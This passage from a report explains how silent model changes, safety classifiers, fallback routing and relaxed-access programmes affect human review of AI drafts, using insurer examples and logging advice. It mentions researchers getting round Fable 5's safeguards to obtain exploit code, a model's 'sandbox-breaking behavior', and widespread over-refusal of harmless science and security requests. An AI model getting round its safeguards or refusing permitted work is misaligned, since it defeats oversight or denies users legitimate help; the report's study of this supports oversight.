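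Resetting the cut-off may also require the provider's help. The Stop TB Partnership notes that only the manufacturer can change it in this kind of software. Chen and colleagues advise running the new version alongside the old one before relying on it, and keeping a way to switch back.

### Confidence scores from language models

A business that uses a language model may have a person review only the answers with low confidence. An update can change these confidence scores, whether they come from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, a confidence rating the model gives when prompted, or how often repeated runs agree.

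Suppose an insurer sends claims to a handler when the model's confidence is below 0.80, and tests an old and a new model on 1,000 past claims with known answers.

| Model and cut-off | Claims the handler sees | Errors among them | Errors nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.80 | 300 | 80 | 20 |
| New model, 0.80 | 120 | 25 | 35 |
| New model, 0.93 | 300 | 50 | 10 |
| New model, 0.88 | 210 | 40 | 20 |

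The new model makes 60 errors instead of 100, but it is more confident, so more errors skip review if the cut-off stays at 0.80. If the insurer fixes the workload at 300 claims, half as many errors go unseen as with the old model. If it fixes the number of unseen errors at 20, the handler reviews 90 fewer claims. The insurer can choose either option, or something in between, but it also needs the right answers for high-confidence claims. It can't get those from handlers' corrections, because handlers never see the claims that skip review.

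Some confidence scores are too coarse for this method. If the new model scores 700 of the 1,000 claims at 0.95, a cut-off can send the handler the other 300 or all 1,000, but not 400. The insurer would then need another signal, such as agreement between repeated runs. Scores can also vary from run to run, so a claim close to the cut-off might go to the handler one day and skip review the next.

If the handler sees the score, a new cut-off solves only part of the problem. She may have learned that the old model was usually right at 0.90 and often wrong at 0.70. Without the constant feedback that Li and Steyvers' participants had, she might keep reading a 0.90 from the new model the way she read one from the old model.

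## How can a model change without a decision by the organisation that uses it?

An organisation can reset a cut-off or warn its reviewers only if it knows the model has changed. Many deployers use software that sends each request to a provider, which runs the model on its own computers and can change it. How much a deployer learns of a change, and how early, depends on how it gets the model.

### Names that move and names that end

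Each request includes the name of the model that should answer it. In 2026 Google pointed the general name "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, and recorded each change in its release notes the same day. An insurer that used this name and didn't read the notes would have changed models twice without deciding to.

A pinned version should stay the same until the provider retires it, but a model's name doesn't always show whether it is pinned. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is a general name for the latest dated release of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed release.

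Providers publish how much notice they give before retiring a model version. The table draws on terms from OpenAI and Microsoft, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Google's *Gemini deprecations* as of June 2026. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

| Provider | Notice promised | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | They fail |
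| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| Google | "Advance notice" of no stated length | Some fail, others go to a newer model |
| Microsoft | Two weeks before a new version becomes the default | The deployer's settings decide |

OpenAI allows itself to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It is giving GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, though neither looks like a preview or a specialised variant. A customer running a dated version of GPT-5 mini asked in *Clarification needed*, on OpenAI's forum, whether a retirement notice covered only that version or the general name too. OpenAI's list includes both.

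Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own service, but tells those who use it through a cloud company to check the retirement date themselves. The dates can differ by weeks. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the last day for Claude Opus 4 on its data platform, while Anthropic's own service kept the model until 15 June. Anthropic announced the retirement on 14 April, so Snowflake customers had 17 days from the announcement instead of 62.

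On Azure, the deployer can set the software to switch to each new default model version, to switch only when the current version expires, or never to switch, in which case it stops working when that version is retired. Whoever set up the claims system may have made that choice years ago, so the claims manager should find out what it was.

Google sometimes replaces a specific model but still accepts requests for it by name. On 8 October 2026 it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its release notes contain no earlier announcement of either switch. Deployers who had requested one of the older models got a different one without receiving an error.

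Planning ahead for a model's replacement may not help, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In June, Google listed 16 October as the earliest possible shutdown date and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement. In September, it wrote that the 2.5 models would stay available until further notice. On 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Google gave 29 days' notice that requests would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An insurer that had followed the June recommendation would have tested its handlers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, not the model that replaced 2.5 Pro.

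For a reviewed process, an error is usually safer than rerouting. An error stops the queue, so somebody has to choose a new model, whereas a rerouted request gives the handler a normal-looking draft from a model she has never worked with. An insurer may still prefer rerouting if an error would stop its claims system the day after a storm. Google uses both approaches, and says that requests for a retired model on its separate Google Cloud service typically return an error.

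### When a supplier chooses the model

Many organisations buy a finished product, such as ChatGPT, without specifying a model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o and three other models would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change for developers who request the models directly. It said business customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. Access to the same model therefore ended on three dates, up to 11 months apart, depending on how a customer reached it.

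Some suppliers let their customers choose the replacement model. Make, a service for automating office work, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they picked a replacement. A supplier of claims software could instead pick the replacement itself without telling anyone.

Bradley, in *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, points out that a laboratory remains responsible for checking its systems even when a vendor decides when to update them and what to change. He recommends contracts that require advance notice, a description of what changed and a waiting period before the update reaches regulated work. He also advises testing occasionally whether the vendor announces its changes. A deployer that buys a finished product has few other ways to get notice. The article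 is partly AI-generated and offers practical advice without data.

### Measured changes under one name

The best-known measurement comes from *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

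Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that these drops didn't show a loss of ability. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which made the test count working code as a failure. The first version of the prime test had contained only primes, and on those the score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The critics then tried numbers that weren't prime, and the March model called nearly all of them prime while the June model called nearly none prime. The model had mostly switched its default answer from "prime" to "not prime". Both sides agreed that its behaviour had changed, and either change could disrupt a process that includes human review. A program that ran the code automatically would have broken, and a reviewer used to looking for numbers wrongly called prime would have had to start looking for primes the model had missed.

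More recent tests found changes over a single month. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with nested exceptions, including 68 cases under an invented law on spacecraft crews. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of these right in March 2026 and 67 in April, although the model name and prompt were the same. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had repeated the seven failed cases ten times each in March and the model got all 70 attempts wrong.

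The cause is less clear. Simpson and colleagues blame unannounced changes to the model. Anthropic says that it never alters the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) behind a fixed name such as "claude-opus-4-6", and that unexpected differences most likely come from an update to the surrounding infrastructure. The researchers' own test software could also be the cause. They had earlier reported a score of 27% for GPT-5.3 on one set of insurance cases, then corrected it to 64% after finding that the software had cut off some answers.

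The other results are weaker evidence of change. GPT-5.4 got 56 of 58 insurance cases right, then all of a slightly larger set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 correct answers on the 68 spacecraft cases. Changes of two cases could easily be chance. The researchers couldn't retest GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had withdrawn it by April, so they had only its saved answers for comparison.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

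A provider may have to suspend a model without notice, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

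The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic maintains that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could do the same. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, though not at first through other companies' cloud services.

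Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects potentially harmful requests and blocks them. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Some false alarms are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false alarms and said it would keep adjusting the classifier.

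Suppose an insurer's programmers start using Fable 5 on 10 June to write fixes for the claims software, and a senior colleague approves each fix. Two days later the requests fail, and the team switches to whatever model is available. The colleague now reviews work from a model that nobody has tested with her. Fable 5 comes back on 1 July, but Opus 4.8 now does some of the debugging, so a fix that Fable 5 used to write may contain a different model's mistakes. The team might still rely on its test from early June because it thinks the model is the same, but that test covered only the first of the three arrangements.

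The insurer could have prepared for the first change by testing another model with its reviewers. The second change was easier to miss. Anthropic's current list of models shows Fable 5 as active, with a retirement date no earlier than June 2027. Neither the interruption nor the classifier appears on the list.

### What pinning fixes

Pinning keeps the weights the same, which prevents silent switches like the two Google made to the model behind "gemini-flash-latest". It also gives reviewers time to learn where one model makes mistakes. Pinning would not have helped in June, because "claude-fable-5" was already the name of a fixed release.

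That time is limited, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, and Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks before Google rerouted its requests. Staying longer on one version also makes the next change larger. An insurer that keeps Claude Opus 4.5 until it retires in January 2027 and then follows Anthropic's recommendation will go straight to Opus 5.5, skipping four releases. That is probably still better for reviewers than four small changes nobody tells them about, because they can prepare for a large change on a known date.

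The provider can also change everything around the weights of a pinned model. Anthropic's examples are the software that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's probabilities. Deployers could once make answers steadier by setting the "temperature", which controls how random that choice is, to zero. Anthropic's newest interface rejects the setting, and Google has marked it for removal.

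Pinning also does not cover changes to the deployer's own prompts and source documents. Some deployers stored their prompts with OpenAI, which set that service to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the prompts into their own software. This is a sensible move anyway, because most companies already keep a history of changes to their code.

### What to log

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, discuss industrial plants where a language model proposes how to recover from a fault and a separate program checks the proposal. They recommend logging the model's name with every decision and replaying a stored set of faults at every update. An update passes if the checking program still accepts the proposals, even if the model words them differently. They also advise keeping the output format fixed,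 because they expect it to break more often than the model's reasoning and because software can easily detect a broken format. The formatting marks in the 2023 study are an example of a broken format.

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) propose logging every search of the source documents, every prompt and every output. Their company sells a system that does this, and they illustrate it with invented figures, but such a log lets a deployer distinguish its own changes from the provider's.

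| What the deployer records | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The model name it requested and any name the provider returns | A general name that moved, or a rerouted request |
| Errors, refusals and notices of blocked requests | Retirement, or new safeguards |
| The full prompt and the edition of each source document | A change the deployer made itself |
| The length, format and response time of each answer | An unannounced change in the model or its settings |
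| Answers to a stored set of past cases | Changes that leave no other trace |

Even an unchanged model can give different answers from one run to the next, so the deployer has to decide how many changed answers justify an investigation. Suppose the insurer reruns 300 old claims every week, and an unchanged model gives a payout different from the stored one on 3% of them, nine claims on average. If the insurer investigates whenever 16 or more differ, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once a year. A change that raises the share to 8% will trigger one in about 97% of runs, but a change that raises it to 5% will trigger one in fewer than half.

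The stored claims should include some likely to trigger safeguards, such as those that mention medicines. The comparison should not rely on another hosted model, because that model can change too. Răduță and colleagues use checks that don't involve a language model, such as whether an extracted amount appears in the document and whether an invoice's items add up to its total.

### Rules that people test and freeze

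Simpson and colleagues propose keeping the model out of live decisions. A language model reads the law or policy and writes its rules as code, citing the passage behind each rule. Experts write test cases, including awkward ones, and the rules must pass them before use. A solver, a program that evaluates logical conditions exactly, then applies the frozen rules to each case. Turning law into code predates language models. In 1986 Sergot and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act as a computer program.

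The invented spacecraft law shows how it works. Crew need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but not on orbital missions (C), and anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt (D). A person meets the requirement if:

A or (B and not C) or D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but satisfies D, so the solver accepts her every time. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected her in all three runs.

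The solver's perfect score on the researchers' 225 cases means little, because it ran the rules that defined the right answers. In a better test, on 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks, the system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. But Simpson and Kozak's company, Aethis, sells the system, and three leading models had matched its perfect score on the insurance cases by April. The stronger argument for frozen rules is that they stay the same when the provider changes its model.

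Frozen rules also change what human reviewers have to catch. If the model misreads "£500 million or more" as "more than £500 million", the solver will get every project of exactly £500 million wrong until someone notices. But reviewers can find that error once, in the rules, before it affects any customer, and a test case of exactly £500 million would expose it. In a pilot on UK immigration cases, Aethis still has solicitors make the final decisions.

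The method also does not remove the hosted model from every step. The solver needs facts in fixed fields, such as the date of the power cut and the value of the food. If a language model reads those from Laura's receipt, a new version can still misread them, and the solver will then calculate the wrong payout even though the frozen rules are correct. The insurer would have to keep reviewing the extracted facts. Some policy terms, such as whether a customer took "reasonable care" of the food, are also hard to write as exact conditions, so the insurer still needs a person to judge them.

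## What can a reviewer rely on when one interface serves models with different safeguards?

Two requests that name the same model on the same day can get answers from different models, or from one model with different limits on what it will do. Providers do this so that they can release their strongest models without giving everyone their most dangerous abilities. A reviewer gets all the drafts in one queue and may not know which model or limits produced each one unless the deployer tells her.

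### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can now apply for access to Mythos.

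Fable's classifiers check every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they also check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything sensitive. For example, a claims handler at a cyber insurer might trigger one by asking for a summary of a claim, because the claim file contains a technician's detailed description of the malware.

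A blocked request often goes to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology in most Claude applications. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 uses the same two fallbacks, while Opus 5 passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but answers biology questions itself. These fallbacks can change. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, every fallback went to Opus 4.8, but by early August biology requests were going to Opus 5.

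Anthropic's main reason for fallback is that the same question can come from a researcher or an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many of them would be harmless. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone else. Anthropic also argued at the launch that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal.

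Users complained about the false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts that the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to Opus. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions among users' concerns. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible filters frustrating but accepts that Anthropic is entitled to them. It more strongly criticizes Anthropic's initial plan to give degraded answers, without notice, to users who seemed to be developing leading AI models. A hidden safeguard of this kind is much harder for a reviewer to handle than a visible switch, because the log shows the usual model even though the answer is deliberately worse.

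Anthropic has since made the safeguards more precise. An August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology requests about as often as the updated Fable 5, 100 biology fallbacks in June would have become about 15 in August and 9 in November.

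Fewer false alarms are good for users, but they also change which model responds. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results. A travel insurance claims handler who had been reviewing Opus's summaries of lab results would therefore have started receiving Fable's, even though nobody at the insurer had changed any settings.

The August update also reached customers at different times. Anthropic's help page dates it to 6 August on Anthropic's own apps and developer platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services "to follow". For a while, Fable 5 might have answered a medical question in the Claude app but not in software that used it through Amazon. A version of the help page that refers to September still had the words "to follow", so the gap may have lasted several weeks, or Anthropic may not have updated that wording.

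### What people see in the app and what a program receives

In Claude's apps, fallback is easy to notice because the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. If the handler then drafts a letter about Laura's spoiled food in the same conversation, Opus will write that too. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

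Companies that build Claude into their own software have to set up fallback themselves; otherwise, a refused request doesn't go to another model. The program receives a refusal as a successful response, with a field that gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. The table draws on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and *Handle streaming refusals*; "streaming" means sending the text to the screen as the model writes it.

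| What happens | What the program receives | What a handler might see |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks the request before the model writes anything | A successful response with no text | An empty field |
| A classifier stops the model partway, with no fallback | A successful response with partial text | A draft that ends early |
| A classifier stops the model partway, with streaming and fallback | Text from both models, with a marker between them | One draft by two models |
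| A later request belongs to a conversation that has already fallen back | An answer from the fallback model, often with no marker | An ordinary draft |
| A classifier refuses one item in a large batch | An item with the status "succeeded" | A finished case without a usable draft |
| The model itself declines | Ordinary text | A polite refusal where the draft should be |

Anthropic tells developers to discard partial text after a refusal. A program that keeps it could give the handler a summary that cuts off after the first of three policy exclusions. The handler might not notice that the other two are missing, since the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages often missed omissions.

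An empty response can be worse, depending on what the software does with it. If a model lists signs of fraud and the screen shows "no concerns" when the list is empty, a refusal looks the same as a clean result. The same happens when an AI checker refuses to read a draft and so raises no flags. In tests of AI models, a refusal is usually mistaken for a failure instead. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide for its testing software, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, just like a task the model tried and failed.

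Software that watches for failed requests will not catch refusals, because they count as successes. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately, count the answers from a fallback model, and raise an alert when the two numbers diverge. The fallback count should exclude later requests that went straight to the fallback model. For example, if a fallback model answered 97 of 100 refused requests and another 40 requests went straight to it, including those 40 would give totals of 100 and 137, which would hide the three cases with no draft.

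If the fallback model is overloaded or the company has reached its usage limit, fallback fails and the program gets the original refusal. An insurer is most likely to reach that limit when claims surge, which is also when handlers have the least time to notice an empty draft.

A system with several agents can also use different models for one case. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that only the agent that received the refusal switches, and that each agent needs its own fallback setting. If a claims system like Nemo ran on Fable, the agent that reads attachments could switch to Opus while the others stayed on Fable, and the claims professional would see only the final summary.

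A company might ask the model to write out its full reasoning for each decision so that a reviewer can check it. Anthropic's classifiers may refuse this request because it resembles an attempt to copy the model's reasoning to train a competing model, and Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this kind of refusal. Developers can instead ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result, which is probably more useful to a reviewer.

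### OpenAI's rerouting and what replaced it

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that field. Many of the checks applied to whole accounts, so a developer whose security work had triggered them could get GPT-5.2 for unrelated work too. OpenAI's request logs recorded which model answered, but at first only a test version of its command-line tool showed a notice on screen. A colleague who approved the developer's code might not have known that the model had changed.

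With GPT-5.6, OpenAI moved to an extra safety check that ran while the user waited. If the answer passed, it continued, and if it failed, the user saw a message that the content couldn't be shown. A user who didn't want to wait could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI said this control would not switch models without telling the user. After a high volume of risky requests, the checks could run for a time on every request from the account.

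OpenAI has since shortened its description of these checks. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an answer may arrive late or not at all, and no longer mentions the option to retry. But an OpenAI help page for approved security customers still lists a message saying that a request went to a fallback model. A deployer should therefore prepare its reviewers for answers that are late, missing or from another model.

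OpenAI may also temporarily suspend a customer's access after suspicious activity on models it rates as high or critical risk in cybersecurity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. If the customer gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned. Otherwise, one person's work on malware claims could stop the drafts for a whole claims department.

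Safety routing also covers topics other than cybersecurity and biology, and the model that receives the conversations can change. In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant, instead of a reasoning model, when a user had selected the automatic setting or a model that doesn't reason at length. A charity that reviews ChatGPT's replies to people in distress would have had to learn how a new model handled the conversations it worried about most.

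### Customers with fewer restrictions

Providers also relax safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI began doing so in February 2026 with a programme for security professionals. To justify the programme, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might send to fix the code and an attacker might send to break in. OpenAI can't tell the two apart from the wording, so it checks who is asking. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

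The programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels, and the effect of each depends on the model. Approval for the lower level, Blue, reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not from the stronger GPT-6 Astra, which requires the higher level, Red. With GPT-6.1 Terra, even a customer with Red approval gets the standard safeguards unless the request goes through the right programming interface with the right setting. OpenAI warns that an ordinary response doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on, so neither the requester nor the reviewer can tell from the answer whether it was.

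People can also lose access. OpenAI requires individual members to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, and they can lose approval if they stop doing so. It also removed some people's access after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply. For those people, the same model may have started refusing work it had done the day before.

Anthropic runs one verification programme for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. According to the help page for Opus 5.5, the cybersecurity programme does not cover that model, but according to the product page for Fable 5.2, which is probably the newer page, it does. A deployer should ask Anthropic which safeguards apply to its own account instead of relying on a web page.

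Approval may not extend to a company's customers. When OpenAI's strongest general model was GPT-5.5, OpenAI limited the programme to approved internal users and told companies to keep it separate from customer-facing products. A security team that tests a model in its approved workspace therefore learns little about how often the same model will refuse requests in the company's public product.

### What a reviewer can infer from a refusal, or from its absence

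Suppose two analysts at an insurer select the same model to check the company's website for weaknesses, and the same manager approves their reports. One analyst has verified access and gets a working demonstration of an attack on the site. The other has standard access and gets a refusal or a more cautious answer from another model. The manager could conclude that the second analyst is less capable, or that the first did something improper, when the only difference is their access.

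The manager might also make a more dangerous mistake. She has learned from the standard account that the provider stops harmful requests, so she may assume that every report she receives has passed that check. But the provider has relaxed the check for the verified analyst because the analyst has promised to test only systems that the company is allowed to test. The manager then has to check whether the company is allowed to test this particular system, which the safeguards never covered.

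For automated security work, OpenAI advises developers to compare every action the model proposes with the approved scope, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for a person's approval, and stop if nobody is available to review them. Verified access makes this human review more important, although the model's smoother answers may make it feel less necessary.

Standard safeguards are also a poor guide to quality. A classifier checks whether a request falls under a blocked subject, not whether the answer is correct. A claims summary that misstates the policy will pass every safety check if it doesn't mention viruses or malware.

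A refusal doesn't show wrongdoing either. OpenAI says a notice of extra checks doesn't by itself mean the user has broken its rules. In the insurer's case, the customer whose files trigger the classifier is the victim of the cyberattack. A handler who treated the block as a sign of fraud would suspect that customer because of the technician's report.

### Sampling by the model that answered

Few requests fall back to another model, which makes the ones that do hard to check. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is for sessions, not requests, and is averaged over all users, so an organisation needs to measure its own rate.

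Suppose the insurer handles 20,000 claims a month and 0.5% of them, or 100, fall back. A manager checks a random sample of 200 claims. The chance that it contains no fallback claim is:

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In 37% of months, the sample contains no claims from the fallback model, and in another 37% it contains exactly one, which is too few to estimate anything. The manager would need to check 598 claims just to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

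The solution is to sample by answering model. With the same 200 checks, the manager could look at all 100 fallback claims and a random 100 of the others. Suppose she finds errors that got past the handlers in eight of the fallback claims and two of the others. Averaging all 200 would give an error rate of 5%, which is far too high because fallback claims make up half the sample but only 0.5% of the work. She has to weight each group by its real share:

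overall error rate = 0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 8% = 2.03%

Among 20,000 claims, this means about 398 errors from the usual model and eight from the fallback model. The insurer could reasonably skip reviewing the fallback claims if every error cost the same. But a business hit by a cyberattack may claim a thousand times more than Laura did for her food, so eight errors on such claims could cost more than the other 398.

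Fallback claims also cluster by subject. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.2 suggest that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, if few blocks fell outside cybersecurity and biology. If 400 of the insurer's 20,000 claims concern cyberattacks, and 90 of the 100 fallbacks occur among them, the fallback model handles 22.5% of those claims and 0.05% of the rest. A handler who specialises in cyberattacks therefore works with two models, while her colleagues almost always work with one.

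If the insurer hasn't recorded which model answered, it can sample by subject as a stopgap. A random sample of 200 of the 400 cyberattack claims would include about 45 from the fallback model, though the manager wouldn't know which ones.

A higher error rate among fallback claims doesn't prove that the fallback model is worse, because those claims may be harder. The insurer can test this by running the 100 ordinary claims through the fallback model. If it makes about as many errors on them as the usual model does, most of the difference comes from the claims' subject, and choosing another fallback model might not help much.

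A smaller insurer with 2,000 claims a month would have only ten fallback claims, so it might want to combine several months. That works only if the fallback model and the classifiers stay the same. Combining biology fallbacks from June to August 2026, for example, would have mixed output from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

If 20 handlers share 100 fallback claims a month, each also sees only about five and is unlikely to learn where the fallback model goes wrong. Assigning all the claims to two handlers would give each 50 a month, but the insurer would then depend on two people and have to train others to cover their holidays. If the insurer uses seeded errors, they should appear in fallback drafts too.

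### What to show reviewers and what to record

Reviewers need to be told when a different model wrote a draft, because they are unlikely to notice by themselves, as the face-search experiment by Mohanty and colleagues showed. They might soon stop reading a model name that appears on every draft, so a notice that appears only when the model is not the usual one would probably work better. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches.

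The notice to the reviewer should be specific enough to act on. For example, "A different model wrote this draft because a safety filter stopped the usual one" gives the reviewer a reason to check more closely. The notice should also make clear that the customer isn't under suspicion. If two models wrote parts of the draft, the notice should show where the second one took over. If there is no draft, the screen should show that the model didn't answer instead of leaving a blank. For work under verified access, the reviewer should see which restrictions the provider has relaxed and which systems the approval covers.

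For each case, the deployer can add these items to its ordinary log:

- The model it requested and every model that contributed to the answer. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever fallback occurs.
- Whether a classifier refused, and in which subject. Anthropic's responses usually include this.
- The fallback setting, including whether the provider or the deployer chose the fallback model.
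- The platform, the programming interface and the access level. Under Daybreak, the answer doesn't reveal whether relaxed safeguards applied, so the deployer has to record the setting it sent.
- What the reviewer did with the draft, so that the insurer can calculate a catch rate for each answering model.

Once an Anthropic conversation has switched to a fallback model, later requests in it can go straight to that model for about an hour. Those answers carry no marker of a switch, because no model refused the requests. Logging software that looks only for the marker will therefore miss them. It can find them by reading the answering model's name from each response and checking the usage record. UK AISI's testing software does this for every task, storing the model requested, the model that answered and the number of fallbacks.

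The deployer can also choose the fallback model. In the simplest setting, Anthropic picks the model, so developers don't have to update a list when its recommendations change. This is a drawback for a process with human review, because the model behind the most sensitive cases could change without notice. Developers can instead name up to three permitted models, which Anthropic suggests for companies that have already qualified a particular model. An insurer that names Opus 4.8 can test its handlers on Opus 4.8 drafts before the first real one arrives.

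Reports of test results should name both the main model and any fallback model. *Behold Mythos!* describes a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis that lists the model as Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8".

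## How can an organisation measure whether its review still works?

An insurer that knows its model has changed still needs a standard for judging whether its handlers catch enough of the new model's errors. Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the heart-sound experiment, propose that oversight succeeds if people working with the AI do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people working without it.

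A process can meet either standard while failing the other. In this invented example, a travel insurer counts wrong payouts in 1,000 claims under three arrangements.

| | AI alone | Handlers alone | Handlers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| New model | 40 | 50 | 45 |

With the old model, handlers make fewer mistakes than the AI because they fix some of its errors, but they would make fewer still without it. With the new model, they do better than they would alone. But they do worse than the AI, because they fix ten of its 40 errors and wrongly change 15 correct payouts. The heart-sound experiment showed both patterns. People using the AI did worse than it did when it was 90% accurate, and worse than unaided people once its accuracy fell.

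Schlicker and colleagues require only one standard to be met, so both rows of the table would count as successes. An organisation should decide before testing which comparison matters. If the AI alone does better, the insurer might limit review to the kinds of claim where handlers improve accuracy. If the handlers alone do better, the AI is saving time but reducing accuracy. Neither comparison shows whether the review is valid, because that depends on the level of error the insurer accepted. If it accepted at most 30 wrong payouts in 1,000, the process fails with both models.

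### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs changed

The rate depends on both the model's performance and the reviewers'. The first two rows below come from the earlier example in which the new model's errors were mostly subtle. The third row shows a much better model. For simplicity, handlers never change a correct output.

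| | Errors in 1,000 claims | Caught | Escaped | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 78 | 22 | 7.8% |
| New model, subtle errors | 60 | 24 | 36 | 2.4% |
| Much better model | 25 | 24 | 1 | 2.4% |

A manager who sees the rate fall from 7.8% to 2.4% can't tell whether handlers are missing one error or 36. A rising rate is just as ambiguous, since handlers may be catching more errors or wrongly changing more correct payouts.

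The override rate becomes useful when compared with an independent measure of the model's errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, recommends this comparison and points out that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. Asking reviewers how well their review works cannot replace the comparison. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the faults.

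### Replaying old cases and running models in parallel

Before switching models, an insurer can run the same recorded claims through the old and new models, several times each, with the same prompt and policy documents, and sort the errors by type. It can then forecast how many errors will get past review by multiplying the new model's errors of each type by the share of that type that handlers used to miss.

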